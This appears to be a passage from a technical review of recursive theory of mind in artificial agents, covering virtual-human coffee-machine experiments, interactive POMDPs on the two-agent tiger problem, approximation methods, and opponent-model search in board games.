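Rudrauf and colleagues numbered the orders differently in the robot and virtual-human papers. In the robot paper, the agent that a second-order subject simulates only has to be able to take into account how the scene looks to someone else at that moment. In the virtual-human paper, the simulated agent has to predict where someone else will go.

| What the agent does | Robot paper | Virtual-human paper |
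|---|---|---|
| Considers only its own view | No theory of mind | Order 0 |
| Also weighs how the scene looks to others now | First order | No separate order |
| Predicts the moves of others who predict no one | Second order | Order 1 |
| Predicts the moves of others who are making predictions too | Not modelled | Order 2 |

In this game, a subject with the robot paper's second-order ability would make the order-1 move. It would simulate another agent that predicts no one and heads for the better coffee at machine 1, so the subject would go to machine 2. To choose machine 1, the subject would have to expect the other agent to avoid that machine, which the other would do only if it had predicted that the subject was going there.

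### Why an error of one is worse than an error of two

The outcome table follows a simple rule, which is a deduction from the game and not a finding of the researchers. Each order avoids the machine that the order below it would choose, so the choices alternate:

| Order | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to machine | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The subject goes to the machine where it doesn't expect the other agent to be. If it misjudges the other's order by one, it predicts the wrong machine and the two collide. An error of two still gives the correct prediction, so they don't meet. In general, the agents collide when the error is odd.

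Suppose the subject believes the other agent is order 0 when it is actually order 2. The subject expects the other agent to go to machine 1 because the coffee is better there. The other agent does go to machine 1, but because it expects the subject to stay away. The subject's prediction is correct even though its explanation is wrong, and nothing that happens in the game will reveal the mistake.

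The same rule fits the A-or-B game that Mu and colleagues gave their language-model agents. The order-1 agent that earned full points with an order-2 partner misjudged its partner's order by two, while the partner judged the order-1 agent's order correctly. An order-2 agent misjudged an order-0 partner's order by one, and the pair scored 0 when the agents remembered only the previous round.

Mu and colleagues found a similar split in two tasks where the agents had to get past each other on a grid. Pairs whose theory-of-mind orders differed by one finished in about 6 to 8 steps on average. The other pairs averaged between 23 and 30 steps, and the limit was 30. These agents could move in four directions, so the problem also occurs in games with more than two options.

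The rule depends on both agents wanting to avoid each other more than they want the better machine. It also assumes that the other agent thinks the subject's theory of mind is exactly one order below its own.

### Working out the other agent's order

When the subject meets the other agent unexpectedly, it uses inverse inference to work out which order would have brought the other there. In the main experiment, the procedure runs as follows:

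1. The subject notes where the other agent is before the doors close.
2. While it cannot see the other, it keeps track of two imagined positions. One is where the other would be by now if it were order 0, and the second is where it would be if it were order 1. At each step, the subject moves both forward.
3. When it sees the other agent, it measures how far each imagined position is from the real one.
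4. It averages the two distances, weighting each by how likely it thought that order was. If the average is small, it keeps its belief.
5. If the average is too large, it adopts the order whose imagined position was closest.

The average in step 4 is

E = (1 − p₁)·d₀ + p₁·d₁

where p₁ is the probability that the subject gives to order 1, and d₀ and d₁ are the distances between the real position and the positions imagined for orders 0 and 1.

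Suppose the machines are 20 metres apart and the subject thinks the other agent is probably order 0, with p₁ = 0.2. The subject goes to machine 2 and finds the other agent there. The order-0 prediction is off by 20 metres and the order-1 prediction is exact, so E = 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16 metres. The subject then finds the value of p₁ that would have minimised E, which is 1. It now takes the other agent to be order 1 and goes to machine 1 in the next trial.

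The formula is linear in p₁, so its minimum is at 0 or 1 unless the distances are equal. The subject therefore goes from doubt to complete certainty after one surprise. If the two predictions had been off by 11 and 9 metres, it would still have become certain of order 1. The initial probability affects where the subject goes first and whether it is surprised, but does not affect what it concludes.

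In the simulations this did no harm, because one of the imagined paths always matched the real one exactly. A less predictable agent could easily mislead the subject. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent, which also keeps one prediction for each order, is more cautious because it adds up the mistakes over many rounds. In one version, each wrong prediction cuts that order's weight to about 37% of its previous value, so a single odd move counts for less as evidence accumulates.

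The subject can infer preferences along with the order in the same way, but this takes more computation. With three possible orders and three possible attitudes toward the subject, there are nine combinations to simulate.

### When the other agent likes the subject

Rudrauf and colleagues tested this wider search in a supplementary experiment with five scenarios. The subject dislikes the other agent and wrongly assumes the feeling is mutual. The other agent likes the subject and would enjoy meeting it. After an encounter, the subject can consider whether the other's preference for it is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.8, using the other's face and direction as evidence, as well as its position. The subject can reason up to order 3 and the other agent up to order 2.

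An agent that likes the subject makes different choices from one that dislikes it:

| The other agent's attitude to the subject | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes it | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 1 |
| Likes it | Machine 1 | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |

At order 0, the other agent goes to machine 1 for the better coffee, whether or not it likes the subject. At order 1, it expects the subject to be at machine 1. If it likes the subject, it has two reasons to go there, the coffee and the company. At order 2, it expects the subject to go to machine 2 to avoid it. If it likes the subject, it follows, because the company makes up for the slightly worse coffee.

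The five scenarios all follow from these choices. In each, the subject starts with the false belief that the other dislikes it.

| Scenario | Order the subject assumes | Real order | Subject goes to | Other goes to | After the first trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Machine 2 | Machine 1 | Still wrong about the attitude |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 1 | Still wrong about both |
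| 3 | 0 | 2 | Machine 2 | Machine 2 | Corrects both |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Machine 1 | Machine 1 | Corrects the attitude, cannot confirm the order |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Still wrong about both |

**Scenario 1.** The subject correctly believes that the other agent is order-0, but wrongly believes that the other dislikes it. The mistake doesn't affect its prediction, because an order-0 agent goes to machine 1 whatever its attitude. The subject goes to machine 2, finds nobody there and concludes that the other is at machine 1, as expected. It continues to believe that the other dislikes it.

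**Scenario 2.** The subject is now wrong about the order as well, but an order-1 agent that likes the subject also goes to machine 1. The two miss each other again, and the subject keeps both false beliefs. According to the table of choices, correcting only the order would have made things worse. The subject would then have expected an order-1 agent that dislikes it, which goes to machine 2, so the subject would have gone to machine 1 and met the other agent there.

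**Scenario 3.** The subject goes to machine 2 to avoid the other agent, which follows it there. The other agent's position alone is consistent with either an order-1 agent that dislikes the subject or an order-2 agent that likes it. Its expression and approach help to distinguish the two. The subject correctly concludes that the other is an order-2 agent whose preference for the subject is 0.8. To use this, the subject has to reason at order 3, predicting an agent that predicts how the subject will try to avoid it. In the second trial, the subject goes to machine 1 and has it to itself.

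This success may not last. One agent wants to meet and the other does not, so wherever they end up, one of them would do better by switching machines. This is the structure of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The experiment stops after two trials and keeps the other agent's order fixed. If the other agent could also learn from its failed attempt to meet the subject, the subject's new belief might soon be out of date.

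**Scenario 4.** The subject correctly believes that the other agent is order 1 but wrongly believes that the other dislikes it, so it expects machine 1 to be free. It finds the other there, looking pleased, and correctly infers that the other likes it. It cannot confirm the other's order, because an agent that likes the subject would go to machine 1 at either order 0 or order 1. The subject keeps believing that the other is order 1 only because it started with that belief. In the second trial it goes to machine 2, which is the right choice whether the other is order 0 or order 1.

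The two explanations could lead to different predictions if the subject liked machine 2 better and the other agent knew it. An order-1 agent that liked the subject would expect the subject to go to machine 2 and might follow it there, while an order-0 agent would still go to machine 1.

**Scenario 5.** The subject assumes the other is an order-1 agent that dislikes it and would therefore go to machine 2. The other is actually an order-2 agent that likes the subject and goes to machine 2 hoping to meet it there. Because the two errors cancel out, the subject gets machine 1 to itself, the best possible outcome, and has no reason to doubt either belief.

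If the subject had corrected only one of the errors, it would have done worse. It would have modeled the other agent as either an order-2 agent that dislikes the subject or an order-1 agent that likes the subject. Either one would go to machine 1, so the subject would have chosen machine 2 and run into the other agent. A partly corrected model of someone can therefore predict them less well than one with two errors.

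In scenarios 1, 2 and 5, the remaining errors didn't harm the subject in this game, because it made the same choice it would have made with true beliefs. They could harm it elsewhere if, for example, it later needed help and didn't ask an agent that would have gladly given it. Like the robot that fled from an agent it thought disliked it, the subject avoids the other agent and so misses the evidence that would correct its beliefs. Here the avoidance works, so the subject doesn't even have a bad experience to explain.

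### How far preferences can shift

The researchers also varied the subject's preferences one at a time to test how sensitive these choices are to the exact preferences. They used an order-1 subject and an order-0 agent, so the subject correctly expected the other agent at machine 1.

| Preference varied | Range | Preferences held fixed | Effect on the subject's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| For machine 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 | Machine 2 at 0.58, other agent at 0.1 | Switches to machine 1, but only after a large increase |
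| For machine 2 | 0.5 to 0.6 | Machine 1 at 0.6, other agent at 0.1 | Switches to machine 2 after a small increase |
| For the other agent | 0.4 to 0.5 | Machine 1 at 0.6, machine 2 at 0.58 | Switches to machine 1 as the dislike fades |

In each test, the choice stayed the same over a range of values and then flipped at a threshold. Small random changes to the preferences did not affect the results of the main experiment.

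The second test also shows that an agent does not always avoid another agent it dislikes. When the subject was neutral about machine 2, it went to machine 1 even though it expected to meet the disliked agent there. With preferences like these, agents of successive orders would no longer alternate between the machines, so misjudging the other's order by one would not necessarily lead to a surprise.

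These tests varied the subject's own preferences but not its beliefs about the other agent's preferences. Because the subject simulates the other agent with the same decision procedure, similar thresholds should apply to the preferences it attributes to that agent. As with the robots, a tiny error that crosses a threshold could then reverse the predicted move, while a larger error that crosses none would not change it.

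The thresholds also limit what the subject can learn. If the other agent's preference for the subject could be 0.01 or 0.1, and both values lead the other agent to the same machine, seeing it there does not help the subject tell which value is correct.

### Using the game to test people

The researchers eventually want to replace the other agent with a person in virtual reality. The subject would then estimate the person's order of theory of mind from where the person goes. The researchers argue that if one virtual human can assess another correctly, it should be able to assess a person too.

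This does not follow from the simulations. The other agent runs the same procedure that the subject uses to simulate it, and in the main experiment the two have identical preferences. Rudrauf and colleagues note that the subject therefore predicted the other's path perfectly whenever it had the right order. People may plan differently, want other things or change their minds on the way.

Identical preferences also make it hard to tell whether an agent has understood another or is just assuming the other is like itself. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reports a test of this with language-model agents.

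The agents read a transcript and named their partner's top priority. The researchers changed only each agent's private table of points, which should not have affected the answer. The agents were right 66.6% of the time when the table matched the partner's priorities and 51.6% of the time when it was the inverse. They had partly projected their own priorities onto the partner, which made them seem to understand the partner better when the priorities matched.

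In the vending-machine game, an agent that attributed its own preferences to the other agent would also be exactly right. The shortcut of using the subject's own table for what the other believes causes no error when the two tables are identical.

Another problem is that the main experiment lets the subject revise only its belief about the other agent's order of theory of mind. A person who goes to machine 2 in both trials may be reasoning at order 1, or may just like the coffee there. The subject would attribute the choice to the person's order in either case, so the test relies on participants adopting the preferences in the instructions.

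Rudrauf and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. They have not compared the results with human data, and the planner is too slow for most real-time experiments unless they restrict its computation. They also leave a systematic study of wrong preferences for later. The five scenarios illustrate what can happen when the subject wrongly thinks it is disliked, but they cannot show how often such errors would persist across more preferences and situations.

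When order and preferences are hard to tell apart, the researchers suggest splitting the experiment into two phases. The subject would first watch the others without taking part, to learn what they like, and then play against them to work out their order. The researchers also propose running many simulations before testing anyone, to find which combinations of order and preferences lead to the same behaviour. If a design cannot separate order from preferences, the experimenters can add conditions that do.

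## The two-agent tiger problem and beliefs about beliefs

The virtual humans at the vending machines went from doubt to certainty after a single surprise. A planner that keeps a probability for each candidate explanation of the other agent can revise its beliefs gradually. The best-known framework for this is the interactive POMDP, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005 in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. They explain it with a puzzle about a tiger behind a door.

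### One agent and two doors

An agent faces two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a prize. The agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen. It receives a reward of 10 for finding the prize, -100 for meeting the tiger and -1 for listening. When the agent listens, it hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time.

This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the true state of the world and has to act on probabilities. If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door is worth

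10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

With one move left, this beats the −1 for listening only if p is above 0.9. If the agent starts at p = 0.5, one growl from the left raises p only to 0.85. A second growl from the left raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97, and opening the right door is then worth about 6.7. Growls from opposite sides cancel out. With three steps to go, the agent should therefore listen twice, then open a door if the growls agree and listen again if they don't.

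### A second agent at the doors

In the two-agent version, the other agent has the same three actions. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door for the next step. The subject's payoff still depends only on its own action and the tiger's location, so the other agent matters only because it can make the subject's information out of date by opening a door.

The doors creak when opened, so a listening subject gets evidence about whether the other agent opened one. It hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right or silence. This observation is correct 90% of the time, and each of the two wrong observations has a probability of 5%.

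The simplest way to handle the other agent is to treat it as noise. In the paper's version, the subject assumes that the other agent opens each door with probability 0.1 on every turn and listens otherwise. Older growls are then weaker evidence, because the tiger may have moved since. Two growls from the left give a probability of 0.95 that the tiger is on the left, instead of 0.97. With these numbers, the best three-step plan for a subject that starts with no information is worth about 1.0, compared with about 2.7 for an agent on its own.

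### A state that includes the other agent's mind

In an interactive POMDP, the subject's uncertainty covers the other agent as well as the world. Each possible state combines a physical state with a model of the other agent:

IS = S × M

Here S is the set of physical states, M is the set of candidate models, and IS is the set of "interactive states". One interactive state in the tiger problem is "the tiger is on the left, and the other agent gives that a probability of 0.85".

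A full model contains the other agent's beliefs and what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call its frame. The frame covers what the agent can do and observe, how it thinks actions change the world, what it prefers, and how it weighs future rewards, including its planning horizon. The subject assumes that the other agent chooses the best action given its beliefs and frame, and picks at random among actions that tie for best. M can also include simpler models with no beliefs or preferences, such as one that gives every action the same probability.

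The framework assumes that agents can neither see each other's models nor change them directly. To change what the other believes, an agent has to change something the other can observe, as Grace does when she gets Harold to look out of the window.

### Strategy level

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the nested models up from level-0 agents, which treat other agents as noise. The strategy levels match the orders of theory of mind.

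| Strategy level | An example of a belief in the tiger problem |
|---|---|
| 0 | The tiger is on the left with probability 0.7. |
| 1 | The other agent probably knows where the tiger is. |
| 2 | The other agent probably thinks that I know where the tiger is. |

The paper's examples stop at level 1. One agent has beliefs about the other's beliefs, but the other thinks only about the tiger, so this is first-order theory of mind. Later work on the same problem extended it to level 2, and Hula and colleagues used the framework to model people in their investment game.

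The nesting has to stop because no program can complete the calculations for infinitely nested beliefs. Self-reference is also a problem, because a perfectly rational agent would have to model the other agent's model of it, which would contain the reasoning the first agent was trying to complete. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this to the halting problem, which Turing showed no program can solve: telling, for every program, whether it will finish.

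In practice, the computation required limits the depth of nesting further. If the subject considers M models at each level, solving a level-l problem requires solving on the order of M^l POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about ten at level 1, a hundred at level 2 and a thousand at level 3. Even a single POMDP can be hard to solve. Whatever level the designer chooses, the subject may fail to predict an opponent that reasons more deeply than its models allow.

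### One update, step by step

The following example keeps the paper's probabilities but adds a second candidate model, so that the subject also has to work out which model fits. The subject does not know where the tiger is. It gives equal probability to two models of the other agent, which differ only in what the other believes:

- The *uninformed* model gives "left" a probability of 0.5.
- The *confident* model gives "left" a probability of 0.99.

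The subject listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. It then updates its beliefs in four steps.

1. **Predict the other's action.** The uninformed agent would listen. The confident agent would open the right door.
2. **Update the tiger's location.** If the other agent listened, the tiger is where it was. If it opened a door, the tiger is now behind a random one. The subject had no information to begin with, so the probability of "left" is 0.5 in both cases until it takes the growl into account.
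3. **Update the other's belief.** An uninformed agent that listened also heard a growl, but the subject doesn't know from which side. It considers both possibilities, which leave the other at 0.85 or 0.15. An agent that opened a door knows nothing about where the tiger went, so it is back at 0.5.
4. **Reweight.** A growl from the left has a probability of 0.85 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 if it is on the right. Silence has a probability of 0.9 if the other agent listened and 0.05 if it opened a door. The subject multiplies each possibility by the two numbers that apply and rescales the results to add up to 1.

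| Model | Tiger | Other's new belief in "left" | Probability before step 4 | Probability after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Left | 0.85 | 0.2125 | 0.684 |
| Uninformed | Left | 0.15 | 0.0375 | 0.121 |
| Uninformed | Right | 0.85 | 0.0375 | 0.021 |
| Uninformed | Right | 0.15 | 0.2125 | 0.121 |
| Confident | Left | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| Confident | Right | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.008 |

The subject now gives "left" a probability of 0.85, as it would have done alone. The silence has also raised the probability of the uninformed model of the other agent from 0.5 to 0.95, and there is about a 71% chance that the other agent now leans toward "left" too. A creak from the right would instead have raised the probability of the confident model to 0.95.

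The robots' forecasts treated a single predicted move as certain, whereas this subject carries all six possibilities into its next decision.

At level 2, the subject has to run the whole procedure again within both the first and third steps. To update the other agent's belief, for example, the subject has to fill in a table like this one from the other agent's point of view, once for every sound the other agent might have heard.

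### What the subject gains over treating the other as noise

The 10% chance for each door in the noise model comes from the same reasoning. If the subject has no idea what the other agent believes, it can spread its probability evenly over all beliefs from 0 to 1. With one step left, an agent opens the left door if its belief that the tiger is on the left is below 0.1 and the right door if that belief is above 0.9, so each door has a 10% chance of being opened.

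The noise model is therefore a reasonable first guess, but it never changes. After listening once and hearing a growl from the left and no creak, the interactive subject predicts that the other agent will listen with probability 0.966, open the right door with 0.025 and open the left with 0.009. The noise model still gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

This can change what the subject does. Suppose it has three steps left, gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and considers the same two models equally likely. That probability is too low for it to open a door at once. According to *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, the noise agent opens a door immediately with three steps left only if its probability is at least 0.955. The subject listens and hears a growl and a creak, both from the right. It listens again and hears another growl from the right.

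| | After the first growl | After the second growl | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive subject: probability of "right" | 0.84 | 0.97 | Opens the left door |
| Noise agent: probability of "right" | 0.55 | 0.87 | Listens |

The interactive subject infers from the creak that a confident agent opened the right door. The tiger has then probably moved, so the subject's earlier evidence for "left" no longer counts. The subject also expects the other agent, which now knows nothing about the tiger's location, to listen next. The two new growls are enough for the subject to open the door it initially thought dangerous, with an expected payoff of about 6.4. The noise agent can't use the creak and cannot tell that its old evidence is out of date.

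Part of this gain is possible without theory of mind. A better single-agent model could link creaks to the tiger moving and discount old growls without attributing any beliefs to the other agent. But it would not predict that an agent who has just opened a door will stop to listen.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the expected payoffs of the two approaches for different planning horizons. With one step to go, the payoffs are the same. With two, the interactive subject does better because it knows the other agent behaves differently when the game is about to end. With three, the gap widens because keeping track of the other agent's beliefs starts to help. The subject still does worse than it would alone.

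These payoffs are expected values calculated from the subject's own beliefs, so they are reliable only if its candidate models are good. In the examples, the subject knows everything about the other agent except its beliefs, and both agents have the same planning horizon.

### When the first belief is wrong

A subject can recover from a bad initial belief as long as it gave the truth some probability. Suppose the other agent always opens the right door, but the subject gives this only 1 chance in 1,000 and otherwise assumes that the other agent always listens. A creak from the right has probability 0.9 under the true model and 0.05 under the false one, so it is 18 times as likely under the true model. Three such creaks raise the subject's probability for the true model from 0.1% to about 85%.

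If the subject had started with a probability of exactly zero, it would have stayed there, because the update multiplies the old probability by how well the model explains the evidence. The subject would attribute every creak it heard to its own mishearing. If its hearing were perfect, the update would be undefined, because every remaining model would give the creak a probability of zero and the rescaling would divide by zero.

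The same problem affects preferences. In the standard update, each candidate's beliefs change over time but its frame stays fixed. The subject can learn the other agent's preferences if they are on the list, but it cannot track a change in them unless the designer has built that possibility into the problem.

Game theorists rule out this failure with a condition called absolute continuity. Roughly, the subject must give nonzero probability to any course of events that can really happen. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi leave open how to meet this condition, but they were considering setting initial probabilities based on the length of the shortest program that produces each model's behaviour.

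Another response is to detect when none of the candidate models fits. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) adds an alarm for agents facing an opponent that reasons more deeply than they can represent. If the agent's observations differ too much from its models' predictions, it stops acting on its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a defensive policy, such as quitting the game even if this lowers its own reward. Such a check could help the subject that kept attributing the mismatch to its hearing. A more sophisticated opponent that knows about the alarm can try to stay below its threshold, but this limits how far it can exploit the agent.

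### Models that need not be told apart

A wrong model of another agent does no harm if it predicts the same behaviour as the right one. Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, use this to reduce the number of models in a graphical version of interactive POMDPs. They call two models behaviourally equivalent if they make the same predictions, and show that the subject agent can keep one model from each equivalent group, give it the group's combined probability, and still choose as well as before.

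With one step to go in the tiger problem, the other agent's infinitely many possible beliefs fall into three groups. It opens the left door if its belief is below 0.1, listens if it is between 0.1 and 0.9, and opens the right door if it is above 0.9. This grouping also makes the zero-probability problem less serious. If the other agent's actual belief is 0.6 and the subject considered only 0.5, the subject still correctly predicts that the other agent will listen at that step.

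When more steps remain, models are equivalent only if they lead to the same whole plan. Agents with beliefs of 0.5 and 0.85 will both listen now, but if both then hear a growl from the left, only the second will open a door. Zeng and Doshi also tried grouping models by their next action alone. This leaves at most as many groups as the other agent has actions, three in the tiger problem, but it usually makes the result approximate because models in the same group can lead to different actions later.

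Checking whether models are equivalent normally requires solving them all first. To avoid this, Zeng and Doshi assume that a model behaves like one they have already solved if the two models' beliefs are close enough. On several two-agent problems, this approach was about ten times as fast as an earlier clustering method, with a similar loss in decision quality.

Models that are equivalent in one task may not be equivalent in another, as with the friendly and hostile agents that chose the same vending machine. A subject that merges them saves time in the current task but loses a distinction it may need in the next.

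### Sampling the possibilities

The table above had six rows because the example allowed only two starting beliefs. With a continuous range of beliefs, the subject needs an approximation. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014; first published in 2009) uses a particle filter, which replaces the full distribution with a random sample of possibilities called particles. Each particle combines a location for the tiger with a model of the other agent.

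The worked example starts with two particles, one with the tiger on the left and one with it on the right. In both, the other agent's belief is 0.5. The program solves the other agent's decision problem and finds that this agent will listen. Each particle then splits in two, one for each growl the other agent might hear, and the program weights the four results by how well they fit what both agents would have heard. When the subject hears a growl from the left and no creak, the weights are 0.65, 0.11, 0.02 and 0.11. The program then draws two new particles at random in proportion to these weights, so likely possibilities tend to be kept and the number of particles doesn't grow. Real runs use hundreds or thousands of particles, because two can easily leave out the true state.

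Representing beliefs becomes harder at level 2. A level-0 belief in the tiger problem is a single number, and a level-1 belief is a curve showing how likely the other agent is to hold each such belief. A level-2 belief would have to assign probabilities to every possible curve, and no fixed number of parameters can describe them all. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz therefore tested a level-2 subject that considered only two curves, one in which the other agent has no idea what the subject believes and one in which it thinks the subject probably knows where the tiger is.

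At level 2, the other agent's belief within each particle is itself a set of particles, so the total grows exponentially with the level. These are the average times for a single belief update in the tiger problem:

| | 500 particles per set | 1,000 particles per set |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.15 seconds | 0.33 seconds |
| Level 2 | 2 minutes 23 seconds | 11 minutes 41 seconds |

Going from level 1 to level 2 multiplied the time by about 1,000 with 500 particles and by about 2,100 with 1,000 particles. The computers were slow by today's standards, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times. Level 2 also needed considerably more particles to reach the same accuracy. The main alternative, which divides the range of beliefs into a regular grid, took about 22 seconds at level 1 and 35 minutes at level 2 with 500 points.

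Planning further ahead takes a lot of computation even at level 1. The subject has three actions and can hear six combinations of growl and creak, so each step multiplies the number of possible future beliefs by 18. By the fifth step there are more than 100,000. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz reduced this number by sampling the observations too, so that the subject plans for only some of what it might hear.

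| Planning horizon | Planning for every observation | Planning for sampled observations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 3 | 1 minute 44 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 4 | 19 minutes 17 seconds | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| 5 | Out of memory | 4 minutes 13 seconds |
| 7 | Out of memory | 11 minutes 52 seconds |

Sampling helps less when there are few observations to leave out. In a larger problem, a drone searched a 3×3 area for a moving target and could receive only three different messages. Sampling hardly reduced the time needed to plan two or three steps ahead, and planning four steps ahead took two hours.

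### How far the approximation can be off

For level 1, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz derive a limit on the error. Its main ingredient is

ε = R · √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

N is the number of particles, R is the gap between the best and worst total reward a plan can bring, and δ is the accepted chance that the estimate falls outside the limit. Because N is under a square root, halving ε takes four times as many particles. The full limit adds up these errors over the planning horizon and allows for the worst case with probability δ.

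In the tiger problem with a horizon of three and 1,000 particles, the error bound was 77.6, while the largest observed error was 2.8. The bound is correct but too loose to show how good a given plan is, though it is tighter than the trivial bound of 298, which comes from assuming the worst possible behaviour throughout.

The formula gives no useful limit on how much reward the subject can lose to approximation at level 2. At that level the subject also approximates the other agent's beliefs, and a tiny error can push the other agent's simulated belief across a threshold such as 0.9. The subject then predicts that the other agent will open a door when it will really listen. The formula cannot rule out that this mistake leaves the subject with as little reward as the worst possible plan.

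The experiments also do not test wrong initial beliefs. In each simulated game, the researchers drew the other agent's starting belief from the subject's own prior, so that prior was always accurate. The results show how well the particle filter approximates the exact calculation, but not how the subject would perform against an agent it did not expect.

### Cheaper ways to nest

More recent work tries to make the recursion affordable by learning part of it, by restricting the models or by cutting the nesting short.

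*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) uses neural networks to pick out the possibilities worth checking. In one test, Alice wants to bring two of ten blocks together on a grid, and Bob tries to help or hinder her. Bob has to infer Alice's goal from her movements, and an observer has to infer Bob's intention, which requires working out what Bob thinks Alice wants. Alice has 45 possible goals and Bob has two, which makes 90 combinations. Checking only six gave about the same accuracy as checking all of them.

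The network's first guess about Alice's goal was right only about 17% of the time. That was enough, because the program still tested each guess by simulating how the agents would act. Random guesses did much worse, and so did a network trained to name Bob's intention directly, without explicit reasoning about what he thought.

In a driving test where cars had to predict what other drivers could see, considering nine possibilities worked about as well as considering all 72. The method also held up better than its rivals when one driver was inattentive. But the observers only predicted others and did not choose moves of their own, and the agents they watched ran the kind of planner the observers assumed. Nobody has tested the method above level 2.

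*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) moves the whole recursion into training. It first trains a set of level-1 agents to adapt to agents that follow fixed, hand-written rules. It then freezes the level-1 agents and trains a level-2 agent to work with all of them. When the level-2 agent meets a new partner, it runs a single network that summarizes the partner's past behaviour, with no nested simulation.

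Agents that learn together often develop private signals that mean nothing to a stranger. Freezing the partner prevents this, because an agent can't develop such a signal with a partner that no longer changes. Biswas and colleagues tested their agents in a cooking game in which two players had to settle on one of three recipes without communicating. The level-2 agents did better than existing methods with unfamiliar adaptive partners. In a study with 25 people, the level-2 agents also completed more tasks and seemed more responsive to their partners.

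Here the set of training partners takes the place of the initial belief. The network may work with a partner unlike any of them, but this is not guaranteed. Biswas and colleagues have not modelled partners above level 1, and they acknowledge that people may not adapt by recursive reasoning at all.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, keep the levels explicit but describe a whole population with one number, λ, its average level. The share of agents at each level follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula that gives every level some probability, however small. The subject starts with an estimate a/b, and after m rounds in which the other played at levels k₁ to kₘ, it revises this to

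λ = (a + k₁ + … + kₘ) / (b + m)

With a = b = 1, the first estimate is 1, and after three rounds of level-2 play it rises to (1 + 6) / (1 + 3) = 1.75. The subject chooses the best response to a mixture of the levels below its own, so it still cannot plan a response to an opponent at a higher level.

The formula assumes that the subject can infer the other agent's level from its behaviour. In the vending-machine game the subject could not do this, because an order-0 and an order-2 agent went to the same machine. Zhu and colleagues have not yet published experiments showing how much this matters.

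To avoid solving a full POMDP, they also use a shortcut called QMDP, which plans as if all uncertainty about the other agent will vanish after the next move. The subject therefore places no value on actions that would help it identify the other agent. In *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, a full POMDP planner reached its goal in five steps on a 3×3 map shared with one other agent. QMDP took six steps, and planners that ignored the uncertainty took seven.

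Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz had suggested using fewer particles at deeper levels, on the grounds that deeply nested beliefs are less likely to affect the decision. *The Theory of Mind Utility* turns a similar idea into a formal rule for how people might limit their own reasoning. The number of branches a person considers at depth k is

b(k) = S · ρᵏ, rounded down

where S is the person's sophistication and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The rule applies from depth 2, since at depth 1 the person considers everyone present. With S = 5 and ρ = 0.7, there are two branches at depth 2, one each at depths 3 and 4, and none at depth 5.

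The reasoning can stop sooner for two other reasons. First, it never goes deeper than the person's own sophistication or the sophistication they attribute to the other, whichever is lower, so a person who underestimates someone will stop too early. Second, it stops when another level would add too little confidence to justify the effort. To judge this, the person needs some idea of what the next level would reveal before working it out.

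The theory describes how an agent estimates what others believe, and a separate process must choose the agent's actions. The accompanying program shows that the definitions are consistent, but no one has yet put the rule into a planner to measure how much time it saves or how many good decisions the planner misses by using it.

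## Board-game search with a model of the opponent

In chess or checkers, both players know the rules and see the whole board, so the planning agent only has to predict what the opponent will play. This makes board games a good place to measure how much a wrong model of another agent worsens play.

Programs for these games usually plan by minimax search. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a rule that estimates how good a position is for the program. It then works backwards, picking the move with the highest score on its own turns and assuming the opponent will pick the move with the lowest score on the opponent's turns. A move by one side is a ply, and the number of plies the program looks ahead is its planning horizon.

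Minimax assumes that every opponent's preferences are the exact opposite of the program's own. A minimax program plays the same way against a novice as against an expert, as Carmel and Markovitch (1994) point out in *The M\* Algorithm*. Carmel and Markovitch in Haifa, and Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues in Maastricht, independently developed an alternative in 1993. Their programs predict the opponent's moves by giving the opponent its own evaluation function. The Maastricht group called this opponent-model search.

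### A tree with two plies

The following example adapts one from *Nosce Hostem* (Donkers, 2003), a doctoral thesis on the method. The subject plays A or B, and the opponent then makes one of two replies. Both columns of scores estimate how good the position is for the subject, so the opponent picks the reply with the lower score in its own column.

| Subject's move | Opponent's reply | Subject's score | Opponent's score |
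|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 7 | 5 |
| A | A2 | 9 | 8 |
| B | B1 | 8 | 6 |
| B | B2 | 6 | 7 |

Minimax uses only the subject's scores. It assumes the opponent will answer A with A1 and B with B2, so it chooses A, which scores 7, over B, which scores 6. Opponent-model search predicts the replies from the opponent's scores. It predicts B1 after B, which is worth 8 to the subject, so it chooses B.

Suppose the opponent actually judges positions as the subject does. It then answers B with B2, and the subject gets 6, two points less than it expected and one less than A would have guaranteed.

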